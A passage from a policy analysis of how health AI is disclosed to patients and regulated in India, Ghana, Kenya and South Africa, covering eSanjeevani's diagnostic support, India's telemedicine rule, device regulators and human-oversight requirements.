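The two kinds of service may become harder to tell apart. According to Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*, Jacaranda has released the LLM behind the service so that others can adapt it for new languages, WhatsApp or subjects such as mental health. Organisations that use the model do not also get Jacaranda's nurses.

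### Do patients know a machine is involved?

Brown and Yamoah argue that patients in sub-Saharan Africa often don't know that AI is involved in their care, because nobody tells them about it, what it does or what rights they have. They distinguish this failure of communication from the technical problem that even developers may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular output. Some educated or urban patients may guess that AI is involved, so whether a patient has any protection depends on what she already knows.

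Brown and Yamoah want health ministries to put three conditions into purchasing contracts for autonomous systems now, without waiting for new laws. First, before relying on a system, a health service would tell patients in their own language that a computer analysed their information, that it works from patterns in data and not from a clinician's judgement, and that they can ask for human review. Brown and Yamoah say a spoken sentence from a health worker or a symbol on a phone screen would be enough, and they prefer either to a long consent form. Second, every system would need a way for a patient or clinician to have a person review its output before it takes effect. Third, patients would receive a plain explanation of what the system found and why.

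The proposal is sensible, but the evidence that patients are uninformed is thin. Brown and Yamoah state that Tanzanian patients are not told when tuberculosis software reads their X-rays. The sources they cite cover the software's accuracy, its intended use in place of human readers and the views of early users, not what Tanzanian staff tell patients. They infer that patients are not told about AI in Zambia's eye and tuberculosis screening because accuracy studies and other documents don't mention disclosure. They cite a review of telemedicine to argue that users of Ghana's symptom chatbots "may" not know an AI is involved. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these systems, and they present their principles as hypotheses for testing.

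Women in the PROMPTS trial heard a general description of the platform and learned that it aimed to reduce delays in seeking care and that their data would be protected. The researchers don't mention explaining which replies would come from software. The consent message that Jacaranda Health described in 2023 asked women for permission to use their data, but such a request doesn't tell them whether a person or software is giving the advice.

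Human review would be easier to offer in some places than in others. PROMPTS already has nurses, so each automatic reply could end with a word that users can text back to reach one. If 2% of questions led to such a request, there would be 300 requests a day. At 20% there would be 3,000, roughly what the whole helpdesk was handling in Hamilton's account. A tuberculosis van without a radiologist would have to send the X-ray elsewhere and ask the patient to wait or come back. Brown and Yamoah leave the feasibility of human review to future research, although their second principle depends on it.

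### What patients say they want

Surveys suggest that many people would accept the software. Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025), in *Nteasee*, surveyed 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa in November 2023. Between 74% and 78% said they would probably trust a health intervention that used AI. But 47% were at least moderately worried, and 66% thought AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense.

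The researchers also showed people a made-up exchange with a health chatbot. Most (61%) judged its answer fully accurate, though they could not check it. The largest group said they would next see a doctor, nurse or other health worker, as the chatbot had suggested. Only 5–8% said they would look for information elsewhere, which Asiedu and colleagues interpret as high trust in the chatbot. But people can also check the answer by seeing a health worker, so the figure may overstate how much they would rely on the answer alone.

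Respondents had to be online, have finished secondary school, read complex English very well and have heard of AI. Most had a degree, and nearly half were in their twenties. They resemble the likely users of ChatGPT more than they resemble the women who text PROMPTS. All answered before the current generation of models. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

The same team interviewed 50 experts from 17 countries, who talked much more about mistrust, colonial history and the need to involve communities. Both views deserve consideration. Experts can see risks that patients don't, but they don't speak for patients and are less likely to live far from a hospital.

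When told that a company collecting health data was international, 56% of respondents rated their privacy concerns as high or very high, compared with 46% when the company was local. 33% said they would still use a tool that worked less well for one group of people, 31% said they would not, and 35% said it depended. People can make that choice only if the provider tells them about the weakness.

### Consent when the alternative is no care

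Informed consent normally assumes that a patient can refuse and receive something else. For Nyiva, at home with a newborn and two other children, refusing the software's advice might have meant getting none. But a lack of good options isn't enough to invalidate consent, since people validly consent to dangerous operations when the only alternative is death.

Who caused the lack of options matters more. A charity that brings a text service to a district without nurses gives patients a new option. If a health service dismisses its nurses and then asks patients to accept the software, a consent message can't make up for the choice they lost.

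Telling patients about the software is worthwhile even when they have no alternative, because it affects how they use the advice. A woman who knows that no nurse has read her message may describe her symptoms more fully or leave for hospital sooner. The survey suggests that patients are at least as likely to trust the software too much as to fear it, so the most useful disclosure would include the limits of the advice, such as the symptoms that call for a trip to hospital whatever the software replies.

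Women could also consent to each part of PROMPTS separately. A woman could accept the reminders, which people write in advance, without agreeing to automatic answers or to the use of her messages in training. Enrolment takes place at the clinic where she receives care, and she may find it hard to refuse a nurse she will need again. Williams describes Jacaranda's existing procedure as double consent, in person and then by text, so Jacaranda already has two opportunities to ask.

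Neither occasion covers the other people who may read the messages. About 10% of the women in the trial relied on someone else's phone. A husband or mother-in-law may be the first to see a reply about bleeding or contraception, and can decide whether to pass it on.

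## India: a rule that only a registered doctor may prescribe

An Indian rule from March 2020 reserves counselling and prescribing for registered doctors and allows AI only to help them. An Indian telemedicine company that copied PROMPTS and let software tell a pregnant woman what to do about her swollen legs would probably break this rule. In eSanjeevani, the government's free telemedicine service, software suggests diagnoses to the doctor. The service passed 500 million consultations in September 2026, so the rule governs many decisions.

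### What the guidelines forbid

The rule is one paragraph of the Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020), which the council's Board of Governors prepared with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Until then India had no guidelines on remote consultations, and a 2018 judgment of the Bombay High Court had left doctors unsure whether such consultations were lawful.

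Under paragraph 5.4, a platform based on AI or machine learning is "not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines". AI may support a registered medical practitioner (RMP, a doctor on a state or national medical register) in evaluating, diagnosing or managing a patient, but "the final prescription or counseling has to be directly delivered by the RMP".

The guidelines define counselling as specific advice to a patient, such as what to eat during cancer treatment or which tests to have before the next appointment. They treat general messages about diet, exercise or hygiene separately, as health education, which the AI paragraph doesn't mention, so software could probably remind a mother to wash her hands. The AI paragraph lets AI help a doctor diagnose, but leaves open whether a program may tell a patient which illness she probably has and do nothing more.

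The paragraph also belongs to a section that covers only platforms through which patients consult a network of registered doctors. A general-purpose chatbot has no such network, so the ban may not apply to it, although the paragraph's wording, read alone, is broad enough to cover it. As a penalty, the regulator can blacklist a platform, which bars doctors from using it for telemedicine. This would ruin a telemedicine company but would not affect a chatbot that employs no doctors.

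### Legal force

The guidelines are binding on doctors because they form an appendix to the Medical Council of India's *Code of Medical Ethics Regulations, 2002*. The board added them through an amendment published on 12 May 2020 and backdated to 25 March, according to Legality Simplified's *MCI notifies Telemedicine Practice Guidelines*. The amendment, reproduced by Medical Dialogues, a news site for doctors, permits remote consultations only if they follow the guidelines. The board could change the lists of permitted drugs itself, but any other change to the guidelines needs the central government's approval.

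The guidelines set no new penalties for doctors. A doctor who breaks them faces the existing ones for professional misconduct, which can include removal from the register.

In 2023 the National Medical Commission, the council's successor, issued new conduct regulations that would have replaced the code, then suspended them in August. Its *Registered Medical Practitioners (Professional Conduct) (Amendment) Regulations, 2023* readopted the 2002 code as if the commission had written it. The notification doesn't mention telemedicine, but the guidelines were part of the code by then and were most likely readopted with it. The AI paragraph appears unchanged since 2020.

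Doctors also have less freedom to prescribe remotely than in a clinic. In a first consultation by phone or text, they may prescribe little beyond over-the-counter medicines such as paracetamol. By video they may prescribe somewhat more, including eye drops for conjunctivitis, and in a follow-up they may refill prescriptions for diabetes or high blood pressure. They may never prescribe narcotics or cancer drugs remotely.

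### Who enters, who sees and who signs

The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, built eSanjeevani, which opened in November 2019. *Adoption and utilization of India’s eSanjeevani national telemedicine service* (Sood, Lal and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of C-DAC and the telemedicine nonprofit Intelehealth, describes two ways of using it. Some patients log in at home and speak to a doctor by video. But more than 93% of consultations up to September 2023 went through a health worker, usually a community health officer at a local health centre, who assessed the patient and called a doctor at a larger hospital.

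Wadhwani AI, an Indian nonprofit, added the decision support in 2023. It explained how the tool works in *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani*, its application to MIT Solve, a competition for social projects.

Suppose the grandmother takes the feverish three-year-old to one of these health centres. The officer records the fever in a form, which then shows questions that medical professionals wrote in advance about how long the fever has lasted, how it began and what other symptoms the child has. A machine-learning model turns the answers into a score for each disease it covers, and the doctor sees the highest-scoring diseases in order. The doctor can question the officer and the grandmother before deciding on a diagnosis and signing an electronic prescription. The officer then provides the medicines and repeats the doctor's advice.

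The doctor has formal authority over the diagnosis and the prescription, but other people have already influenced both. The officer decides whether to call a doctor. The people who wrote the form chose which symptoms it asks about. The software recommends a hospital department, so it influences which doctor the patient sees. The paragraph on AI covers neither that referral nor the choice of questions.

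The model covers 31 diseases. If meningitis is not one of them, it won't appear on the doctor's list, however carefully the officer fills in the form. The developers added rules that stop the software from making a suggestion that might be wrong. This is sensible, provided the doctor doesn't take an empty list as reassurance.

### How many decisions involve the AI

India's eSanjeevani service handles 250,000 to 300,000 consultations a day, with a one-day record of 630,315, according to IANS's *India's 'eSanjeevani' crosses 50 crore teleconsultations* (2026; 50 crore is 500 million). It connects about 142,000 health centres to 19,473 hospitals and other medical hubs.

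The government has published two very different accounts of how often the AI is used. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) reports that more than 282 million consultations have used AI-generated diagnosis suggestions since April 2023. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, gives 282 million as the number of consultations held between April 2023 and November 2025, and reports that AI-recommended diagnoses helped 12 million patients.

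The second account is easier to believe. The service passed 100 million users in February 2023, and an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, put the total at over 340 million consultations two years later. With the 500 million in September 2026, these figures imply roughly 300 million consultations in the period. If the strategy's number were right, the AI would have suggested diagnoses in nearly all of them, which seems too many for a model that covers 31 diseases and sometimes gives no answer. The 282 million is probably the total number of consultations on the version of the platform that includes the tool, and the 12 million is probably the number of patients whose doctors received or used a suggestion. If so, the AI contributed to about 4% of consultations, and doctors decided the rest without it.

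There is little evidence on whether the suggestions are good, and neither of the following papers is an independent evaluation. Sood and colleagues, many of whom work for C-DAC, counted consultations but did not study patient outcomes. *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani*, a preprint from the government AI centre that developed the tool, reports better diagnostic precision, but its abstract gives no figure.

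According to the preprint, the developers started with 64 million old consultations and extracted 220,000 records with usable medical coding, about one in 290. They identified 29,000 symptoms in these records, narrowed the list to 115, and later expanded it to 300. Wadhwani AI had found that doctors and patients often recorded symptoms inaccurately on the old platform and that doctors made limited use of standard treatment protocols. If the model also learned its diagnoses from those records, it may reproduce the doctors' habits and mistakes.

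### What a signature proves

Paragraph 5.4 requires a registered doctor to issue the prescription, but compliance doesn't show whether the doctor or the AI made the decision. A doctor who reads the AI's top suggestion aloud and signs a matching prescription complies, as does one who ignores the AI's list and questions the patient for ten minutes.

Intelehealth's *Meet Ayu* (2022) cites a World Bank study in which the average primary care consultation in India lasted two and a half minutes. It also cites research in which licensed providers completed only 16–22% of the essential steps in taking a patient's history. Those figures are for in-person visits, and the data that Sood and colleagues used did not include the length of eSanjeevani calls. A remote doctor with two and a half minutes would have to read the form, hear from the officer, confirm the patient's identity and consent, and write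 the prescription, leaving little time to think of a disease that isn't on the list.

In September 2023, the service was handling 200,000 to 250,000 consultations a day, or about seven to nine for each of the 29,114 doctors who had given at least one that year. This low average is a poor guide to a doctor's workload on a busy shift, because many of those doctors may have worked on the platform only occasionally. Use was also very uneven, with Andhra Pradesh alone accounting for more than a quarter of all consultations. Wadhwani AI, which had access to the records, listed high patient load among the platform's problems.

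In the direct-to-patient service, doctors recorded symptoms as diagnoses, entering "fever" about 1.06 million times and "headache" about 650,000 times. This suggests haste, or at least caution. Under the guidelines, prescribing without at least a provisional diagnosis is professional misconduct, though a doctor who writes "fever" and recommends paracetamol and a clinic visit may be acting reasonably. A ranked list of possible causes could help most in these cases, because it might prompt the doctor to ask about other symptoms, such as a stiff neck.

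The doctor has ample formal power to disagree with the software. The guidelines let her ask for more information, a video call or a test, and end a remote consultation at any point. If the decision depends on a physical examination, she must not proceed until someone has arranged one. In an emergency, she must tell the patient to see a doctor in person as soon as possible. But each of these choices makes a patient travel or the next one wait, while accepting a plausible suggestion takes seconds. Penda's clinical officers adopted more than half of the harmful advice they received in 2024, even though they had the patient in front of them.

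C-DAC could find out whether the same thing happens in India. It could hide the list from doctors in a random sample of consultations and compare their diagnoses with those of doctors who saw it, or ask doctors to enter their own diagnosis before the list appears. It could also measure how often doctors choose the first disease on the list and how quickly they sign. If they nearly always sign for the first suggestion within seconds, the software has most of the practical authority, even though only a registered doctor may prescribe.

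That question will become more pressing if software also drafts the prescription. Microsoft, whose cloud hosts eSanjeevani, presents its AI as a basis for better diagnosis support and simpler prescriptions on the service. The guidelines would allow a doctor to sign a prescription written by software, provided she delivered it herself.

### People the rule doesn't reach

Community health officers comply with the rule when they call a doctor. They must first obtain the patient's consent, and may then explain the doctor's advice and hand out the medicines. It is much less clear whether an officer may use AI without calling a doctor. The guidelines bar AI from counselling patients and allow it to assist doctors, but don't mention AI that advises a nurse or a village health worker. India's Accredited Social Health Activists have already tried LLM chatbots in research, and paragraph 5.4 doesn't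 clearly permit or forbid them.

Screening software can also fall outside the rule because it doesn't prescribe anything. The ministry's strategy describes two such tools: MadhuNetrAI, which lets non-specialist health workers screen retinal photographs for diabetic damage, and Cough Against TB, which has screened more than 160,000 people for tuberculosis. A person with a negative result may never see a doctor, so the result can be the final decision without a doctor's signature, as a low score is in tuberculosis screening elsewhere.

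Practitioners of Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani, India's traditional systems of medicine, have their own registers and their own rules, set out in the Central Council of Indian Medicine's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines for Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani Practitioners* (2020). India also has many unregistered village practitioners. An unregistered practitioner can ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and sell the patient an antibiotic on its advice. He is already breaking the law by practising, but the medical commission can't strike him off because he isn't registered. The rule therefore imposes the most duties on the practitioners who were already the easiest to hold accountable.

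The telemedicine guidelines also do not apply when doctor and patient are in the same room. *'Smart doctor' powers digital health push* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the government plans to put a decision-support tool from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in nearly 70,000 public and private hospitals. Only doctors may prescribe there too, but they and their employers will not have paragraph 5.4's rules on what the software may do.

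### Four authorities, one tool

The medical commission regulates doctors, while other bodies are responsible for software, research ethics and national policy.

| Authority | Main document | What it could do about eSanjeevani's AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Medical Commission | Telemedicine guidelines, 2020 | Discipline a doctor, or bar doctors from using the platform |
| Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation | Medical Devices Rules, 2017 | Require a licence if the tool counts as a medical device |
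| Indian Council of Medical Research | Ethics guidelines for AI, 2023 | Guide researchers and the committees that review their work |
| Ministry of Health and Family Welfare | National strategy, 2026 | Change or withdraw the tool, since the ministry runs the service |

The second body regulates drugs and devices. In April 2020, India extended its device law to software that the maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, so a program that ranks possible diagnoses appears to count as a medical device. It is unclear whether eSanjeevani's tool has a licence. Even if it does, a device assessment would mainly cover the product, and a safe product can still do harm when doctors have no time to question its suggestions.

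The research council's guidelines are applied to AI tools mainly by ethics committees, and the ministry acknowledges in its strategy that many committees are not yet equipped to judge AI. They may not know how to check whether the data represent the patients, or what happens when a model changes after approval. Once a tool has moved from research into routine care, it is also less clear that a committee must review it.

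The 2026 strategy goes further on responsibility than the other documents but has the least force. It is a guiding framework for states, regulators and companies to adapt, not a law. It gives decision support for clinicians as its example of a high-risk tool that could need stringent oversight. It also recommends monitoring tools after deployment, defining the roles of people and AI in each workflow, and creating units in health departments to oversee them. Under the strategy, people must remain accountable for what AI does, "based on the function they perform". Liability for harm would depend, case by case, on whether the developer, the organisation that deployed the tool, the service provider or the user had caused it.

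The ministry launched the strategy together with BODH, a platform for testing health AI, according to IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH*. BODH could supply the independent accuracy figures that eSanjeevani's tool lacks, but it would not measure what doctors do with the tool's suggestions.

The strategy describes India's current arrangements as "partially fragmented". Suppose the form never asks about a symptom, the model ranks the wrong disease first, and a doctor in the middle of a long shift signs off on it. The commission can discipline the doctor, and the device regulator can examine the software if it has licensed it. No authority in the table is clearly responsible for asking why the doctor had so many patients that day. State governments often determine that workload, because health is a state responsibility in India.

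The ministry also both runs eSanjeevani and wrote the strategy, and the government it belongs to must approve changes to the telemedicine guidelines. The commission could in theory blacklist the platform, but that would cut off more than 250,000 consultations a day, and it seems very unlikely that any regulator would do so over a flaw in the diagnosis list.

### One person who answers

The rule's main advantage is that a patient who is harmed knows whom to complain about. A platform must give each doctor's name, qualifications and registration number, and have a way to handle complaints. The doctor must introduce herself, put her registration number on the prescription and keep a record of the consultation. Medical Dialogues reports that in 2026 the commission proposed adding disciplinary action and licence status to the national register, which would make a doctor's record easier to check.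 Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot has none of these protections.

The rule was also quick to introduce because doctors already had a register and a disciplinary code. It protects their jobs and, to some extent, their judgement, since a telemedicine company cannot dismiss its doctors and let the software prescribe.

But the doctor who answers for the decision did not choose the software, can't change the questions it asks and may not control the length of her queue. The commission can discipline her today, while the strategy's plan to share liability with developers and deployers remains a recommendation. A rule meant to keep authority with the doctor can therefore leave her with the blame for a decision that other people largely shaped. Mussie objects to a similar division, but here the doctor's own government owns the tool.

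Requiring a doctor also disadvantages patients who can't reach one. In the Rwandan study, LLMs' written answers scored higher than those of local general practitioners, so in some places the rule may keep patients from getting better advice than they otherwise would. This disadvantage will grow as models improve. eSanjeevani reduces it by giving places without a doctor remote access to one, though only while the health centre is open or the patient has a working internet connection.

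The case for requiring a doctor's signature is stronger for prescribing than for counselling. A wrong drug can injure someone within hours, and a dispensing worker needs an instruction she can rely on. But some counselling is simple and urgent. If a woman messages a telemedicine platform at night to report heavy bleeding after giving birth, the safest reply is to tell her to go to hospital immediately. Read literally, paragraph 5.4 would stop the software from saying this until a doctor came online.

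## Ghana, Kenya and South Africa: which authorities regulate health AI

In Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, the most detailed rules on health AI regulate the product, whereas India's telemedicine rule regulates the doctor who signs the prescription. A device regulator decides whether companies may sell the software, and older laws on professional conduct, patient data and negligence cover much of the rest. No African country had passed a law specifically on AI by September 2025, according to Apiko and Musoni.

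General device laws already cover a lot of AI, even where their definitions of a device don't mention it. *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* found no mention of AI in the device definitions of any of the 12 countries it covered. South Africa's definition includes software, as does the Kenyan definition reproduced in RegDesk's *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*. Software that a company sells for diagnosing malaria is a device under either definition, whether or not it uses AI.

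### The main authorities

| | Ghana | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulator | Food and Drugs Authority (Ghana FDA) | Pharmacy and Poisons Board | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) |
| Rules on medical software | Registration guideline, 2017 | Guideline published in April 2026, possibly still a draft | Guidance on AI devices, September 2025 |
| Before sale | Registration of the product | Proof that the software is safe and accurate | A licence for the company, a list of its products, and foreign approval for higher-risk ones |
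| After sale | Regulator can suspend or cancel registration | Maker must keep monitoring the product | Regulator can demand corrections, or suspend or revoke authorisation |
| Health workers' conduct | Medical and Dental Council, among others | Clinical Officers Council, among others | Health Professions Council, among others |
| Patient data | Data Protection Commission | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Information Regulator |

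A professional council can discipline a clinical officer who follows bad advice from an AI tool, but it has no power over the company that made the software. Data-protection authorities can ask where the company sends patients' notes, but not about the quality of the advice. Apiko and Musoni consider many African data laws outdated on accountability, third-party access and foreign cloud services, which are all central to an imported LLM. Health ministries have most influence as buyers, because they decide which tools public clinics use.

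Courts become involved only after a patient is harmed. In *The digital health vacuum*, Mensah (2026) imagines a doctor in Accra whose diagnostic software misses a warning sign, and argues that Ghanaian law does not settle who is liable.

Agyei's narrower claim, that some law applies but responsibilities are poorly assigned, is more convincing. A Ghanaian patient could presumably sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence even without a law on AI. A claim against the developer would be harder. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, notes that Commonwealth countries have generally not applied strict product liability (liability without proof of fault) to software unless legislation requires it. A family in Accra or Nairobi would probably have to prove that the developer was careless, without being able to inspect the program.

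South African patients might also have a constitutional argument. *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology* points out that a biased algorithm could breach the constitution's ban on unfair discrimination. The paper also recommends a way to trace the software's output, so that a court could find where an error began.

It is easier to find descriptions of these powers than examples of their use. SAHPRA's guidance explains that it can suspend a product but names no product it has suspended. Kenya's device regulator decided not to regulate Penda's LLM tool. *Enforcement Gaps in AI for Health Governance* (Syed, 2026) compares Kenya with Ghana and notes that both have digital health strategies and data-protection laws, but that governments' capacity to enforce such rules varies widely.

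### One imported tool in three countries

Suppose an American company sells a tool that reads a health worker's notes on the feverish three-year-old, suggests a diagnosis and treatment, and advises whether to send the child to hospital. The tool sends the notes to a general-purpose LLM on servers abroad, and no regulator has approved it.

The company may not have needed approval at home. The US Food and Drug Administration (US FDA) exempts some decision support software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Xu argues that LLMs don't meet this condition, because a model's explanation is also generated text and the sources it cites may not support its advice. Even if Xu is right, a company that thinks its tool is exempt has no reason to apply for approval.

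In Ghana, the tool would need to be registered. Ghana's *Public Health Act, 2012* restricts the import of medical devices and provides for their registration, and Ghana FDA (2017) set out how this applies to software. MedDeviceGuide's *Ghana FDA Medical Device Registry* adds that nobody may use an unregistered device, so a clinic could also break the law by using an unregistered tool. The regulator wrote its software guideline before anyone was using LLMs in clinics, and would have to adapt criteria meant for more predictable programs. Enforcement would also be difficult because a tool that runs over the internet doesn't pass through a port, where customs officers could stop an unregistered device such as a scanner.

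Which authority regulates health AI in Kenya depends on the new guideline. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported in April that makers must now prove their software is safe and accurate before selling it. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the same document a draft, and in May *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Board was still drafting the rules. The Board most likely published a draft in April. It is unclear whether the guideline has since taken effect.

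If it has, or does, the company will have two problems. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the Board's work on devices, told The Star that AI tools should be trained on Kenyan data. The company cannot retrain another firm's LLM from scratch, but it could test the tool on Kenyan patients, which would show more directly whether the advice suits them. Developers must also show that they store data in Kenya and don't share it with third parties. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out any tool that sends notes to a foreign LLM, including Penda's AI Consult. The company would have to run a model inside Kenya, or persuade the Board that the requirement doesn't cover notes without names.

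South Africa has the strictest written rules of the three, but it has not started registering individual devices under its December 2016 regulations. Until it does, an importer needs a licence for its business and must list the devices it brings in, according to SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

The hard part is the risk class, which runs from A (lowest) to D. Software that directly influences clinical decisions will probably fall into C or D if a mistake could seriously harm the patient, such as a child with meningitis. For these classes, SAHPRA asks for proof of approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by WHO. Our company has none of these. It could ask SAHPRA to accept the best information available instead, an option for makers of generative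 AI who can't meet a standard requirement. If SAHPRA agreed that the tool belonged in class B, the company could sell it without foreign approval.

An LLM tool built in Johannesburg for South African clinics would face the same obstacle. Its developer would apparently need approval from a foreign regulator or WHO before getting approval from South Africa's regulator. No African regulator is on the list, so registration in Ghana wouldn't help.

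### How general-purpose models escape device law

Whether a product counts as a medical device usually depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A thermometer is a medical device because its maker sells it for measuring fever. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can say it sells a writing and research assistant, even if thousands of nurses use it to choose antibiotics.

SAHPRA partly accepts this reasoning. It does not consider an LLM with no specific medical purpose to be a medical device, but the LLM becomes one when somebody adapts it to a medical purpose. A written instruction can be enough to do this. By that standard, Penda's tool would be a device in South Africa because Penda wrote instructions telling GPT-4o to check clinical notes.

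This approach closes one gap but shifts the regulatory burden to the organisation that adapts the model. A clinic that writes a page of instructions may count as a device manufacturer, with duties to manage risk, run validation studies and monitor performance. OpenAI, which knows far more about the model, may have no manufacturer's duties because it sold only a general-purpose product. SAHPRA recognises part of the problem. Companies seldom disclose how they trained their models, so regulators would treat the LLM as software of unknown provenance, which needs extensive documentation. SAHPRA knows of no supplier that has met those requirements.

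LLMs are also harder to test than the X-ray software used in tuberculosis screening. That software produces a number, which evaluators can compare with laboratory results from a few hundred people. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, and SAHPRA doubts that any study could cover the almost infinite range of patients and questions. It therefore wants developers to choose a specific use and build in limits that restrict the tool to it. That would be sensible for Penda, but it would remove much of the reason for using an LLM in a clinic that sees every kind of illness.

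No such limits apply to a nurse who uses a chatbot on her own phone, because nobody has adapted the chatbot. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* places much current use of general-purpose AI in this regulatory grey zone. Companies that launch services specifically for health, as several did in early 2026, find it harder to argue that their product has no medical purpose. Kenya's guideline covers symptom checkers but leaves out most apps for exercise, sleep and diet, so a company has some incentive to describe its chatbot as a wellness product.

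### Borrowing another regulator's decision

Regulatory reliance is attractive because every regulator in these countries has too few experts for the products it must assess. Apiko and Musoni report that approval of diagnostic equipment in Africa can take up to a decade. If a scanner's wiring has already been checked in Europe, a Ghanaian engineer gains little by checking it again. Ghana has had a general policy on reliance since Ghana FDA's *FDA Reliance Guideline on Regulatory Decision-Making* (2023) came into force in March 2023.

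South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, would use foreign decisions for new products and also for clinical trials, inspections, monitoring after sale and the import of donated devices, under its *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2025), a draft published for comment. The rules on donated devices matter for donor programmes, where equipment may arrive before anyone has consulted the clinics. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, SAHPRA would often check only "sameness", meaning that the product is identical to the one the foreign regulator approved.

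Whether the product is the same is a good test for a scanner but a poor one for much AI, because an identical product may be used with different patients, staff and internet connections. Google's eye software had European certification when it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken by Thai nurses. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (Shahid, Nisha and colleagues, 2026) cites a model from a high-income country that performed significantly worse in a Vietnamese hospital. With an LLM, it is hard to establish even that the product is the same, because the supplier can update the model without changing the product's name.

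A foreign regulator may also have approved a tool on the assumption that a doctor will review its output. If an African clinic gives the tool to a nurse working alone, the approval was for a different use. SAHPRA can respond by asking for more evidence of local suitability, even for a product approved elsewhere. It expects makers who trained a model abroad to show how it performs on South Africans. It also suggests that makers track cases in which clinicians rejected the software's advice, which is the kind of information that was missing for Babyl.

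African regulators would work most efficiently if they accepted foreign checks of engineering, security and manufacturing and spent their time testing how the tools work with local patients and workflows. A test in a few clinics would cost far less than a full assessment and would probably have exposed the problems in Thailand.

Kenya may soon rely more heavily on the United States. Muchangi (2025) reports that a five-year health agreement between the two countries commits Kenya to accept US FDA authorisations by December 2026. The agreement covers medicines, vaccines, diagnostics and "other health-related innovations", which may or may not include AI software. If AI software is included, Kenya could have to accept a tool approved for American hospitals while its own Board is asking developers for Kenyan data. The agreement would not help with exempt decision support, which has no FDA authorisation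 for Kenya to accept.

### Must there be a human in the loop?

SAHPRA mentions human oversight and a fallback for software failure as safeguards that makers of high-risk AI might use, but it does not require a doctor to approve each output. International documents go further. In 2024, two legal scholars in South Africa reviewed them to see whether they suit places with too few medical experts.

The scholars compared the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal. The ethics guidelines describe several degrees of control, in which a person may be able to intervene in every decision, may only help design and monitor the system, or may decide when and whether to use it. UNESCO wants people to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. The AI Act requires human oversight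 of high-risk systems, including medical ones, by someone with the competence and training to understand an output and reject or reverse it.

The scholars concluded from the wider literature that human review serves to correct errors, protect patients' values, explain results and make someone responsible, and that the reviewer should be a medical expert. They argue that this requirement is impractical in a clinic that uses AI because it has no such expert.

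They recommend starting from the human right to benefit from scientific progress. Governments would have a duty to make useful AI available, to certify and regulate it before use, and to provide legal remedies for harm. Oversight would move from the health worker to the state. They take some inspiration from China, which they say promotes medical AI to improve rural access, while they see Europe as concentrating on preventing harm.

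The proposal is right that a rule doesn't protect anyone if it can't be followed, and it places responsibility with an institution that can act on it. But it depends on a capable regulator, and South Africa's regulator had not yet begun registering devices when it published its AI guidance a year later. Certification also can't catch a mistake the software makes about a particular child. It works much better for X-ray software, which does one task and gives a measurable result, than for an LLM whose answers are open-ended.

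The scholars may also expect too much of the human. They define a low-resource setting by its lack of medical experts, but many such clinics have a nurse or clinical officer. These workers may be poor substitutes for a specialist at reading X-rays, but they can notice that the software has the wrong age for a patient or that a child with a "mild" illness won't wake up. A rule could require them to check what they are competent to check and leave the rest to certification.

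European requirements may affect African clinics indirectly. SAHPRA accepts European certification as evidence for higher-risk devices, so as the EU AI Act's duties take effect, some tools sold in South Africa will have been designed for oversight by a trained person. Clinics that use these tools will still have to provide someone trained to oversee them.

### What the African Union can do

The African Union has a 2024 continental AI strategy, a data policy framework, and a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data called the Malabo Convention. Its public health agency, Africa CDC, has a strategy that encourages supervised spaces for testing AI. These documents can influence national laws, but none of them creates an authority that can approve a diagnostic tool or take it off the market. Agyei, who reviews policy in Ghana and the African Union, proposes duties for each stage of a tool's life.

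Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues, a group that includes the head of Africa CDC, were still asking for a common ethical framework in March 2025 (*Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response*). According to Apiko and Musoni, the African Medical Devices Forum, which has worked since 2012 to align national rules on devices, had not issued guidance on clinical AI by September 2025. That may change, because Wairimu, who leads the Kenyan work on software, also chairs the forum. The forum could also work from Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025).

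African regulators have a strong case for working together. AIthropology Lab's *Accra, nea efi dan no mu ba abɔnten* (2026), a report in Twi on a summit in Accra, describes a warning from Arnold Kavaarpuo, head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, that no African regulator could govern the technology alone because its power runs through cloud services, payments, digital identity and AI models. A company can ignore one small market more easily than a group of countries that all ask for the same evidence.

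Critics of African governments often cite an unreliable figure, that only 4 of the continent's 54 countries have a national strategy for AI in health. Shahid and colleagues give it in their text as the number of countries with a national AI strategy of any kind, but in a table as the number with a strategy for health AI. Their source is a 2023 blog post, and the figure dates from 2022. They also report that 7.4% of all low- and middle-income countries have an AI strategy, which is the same percentage as 4 out of 54, so someone may have confused Africa with this much larger group.

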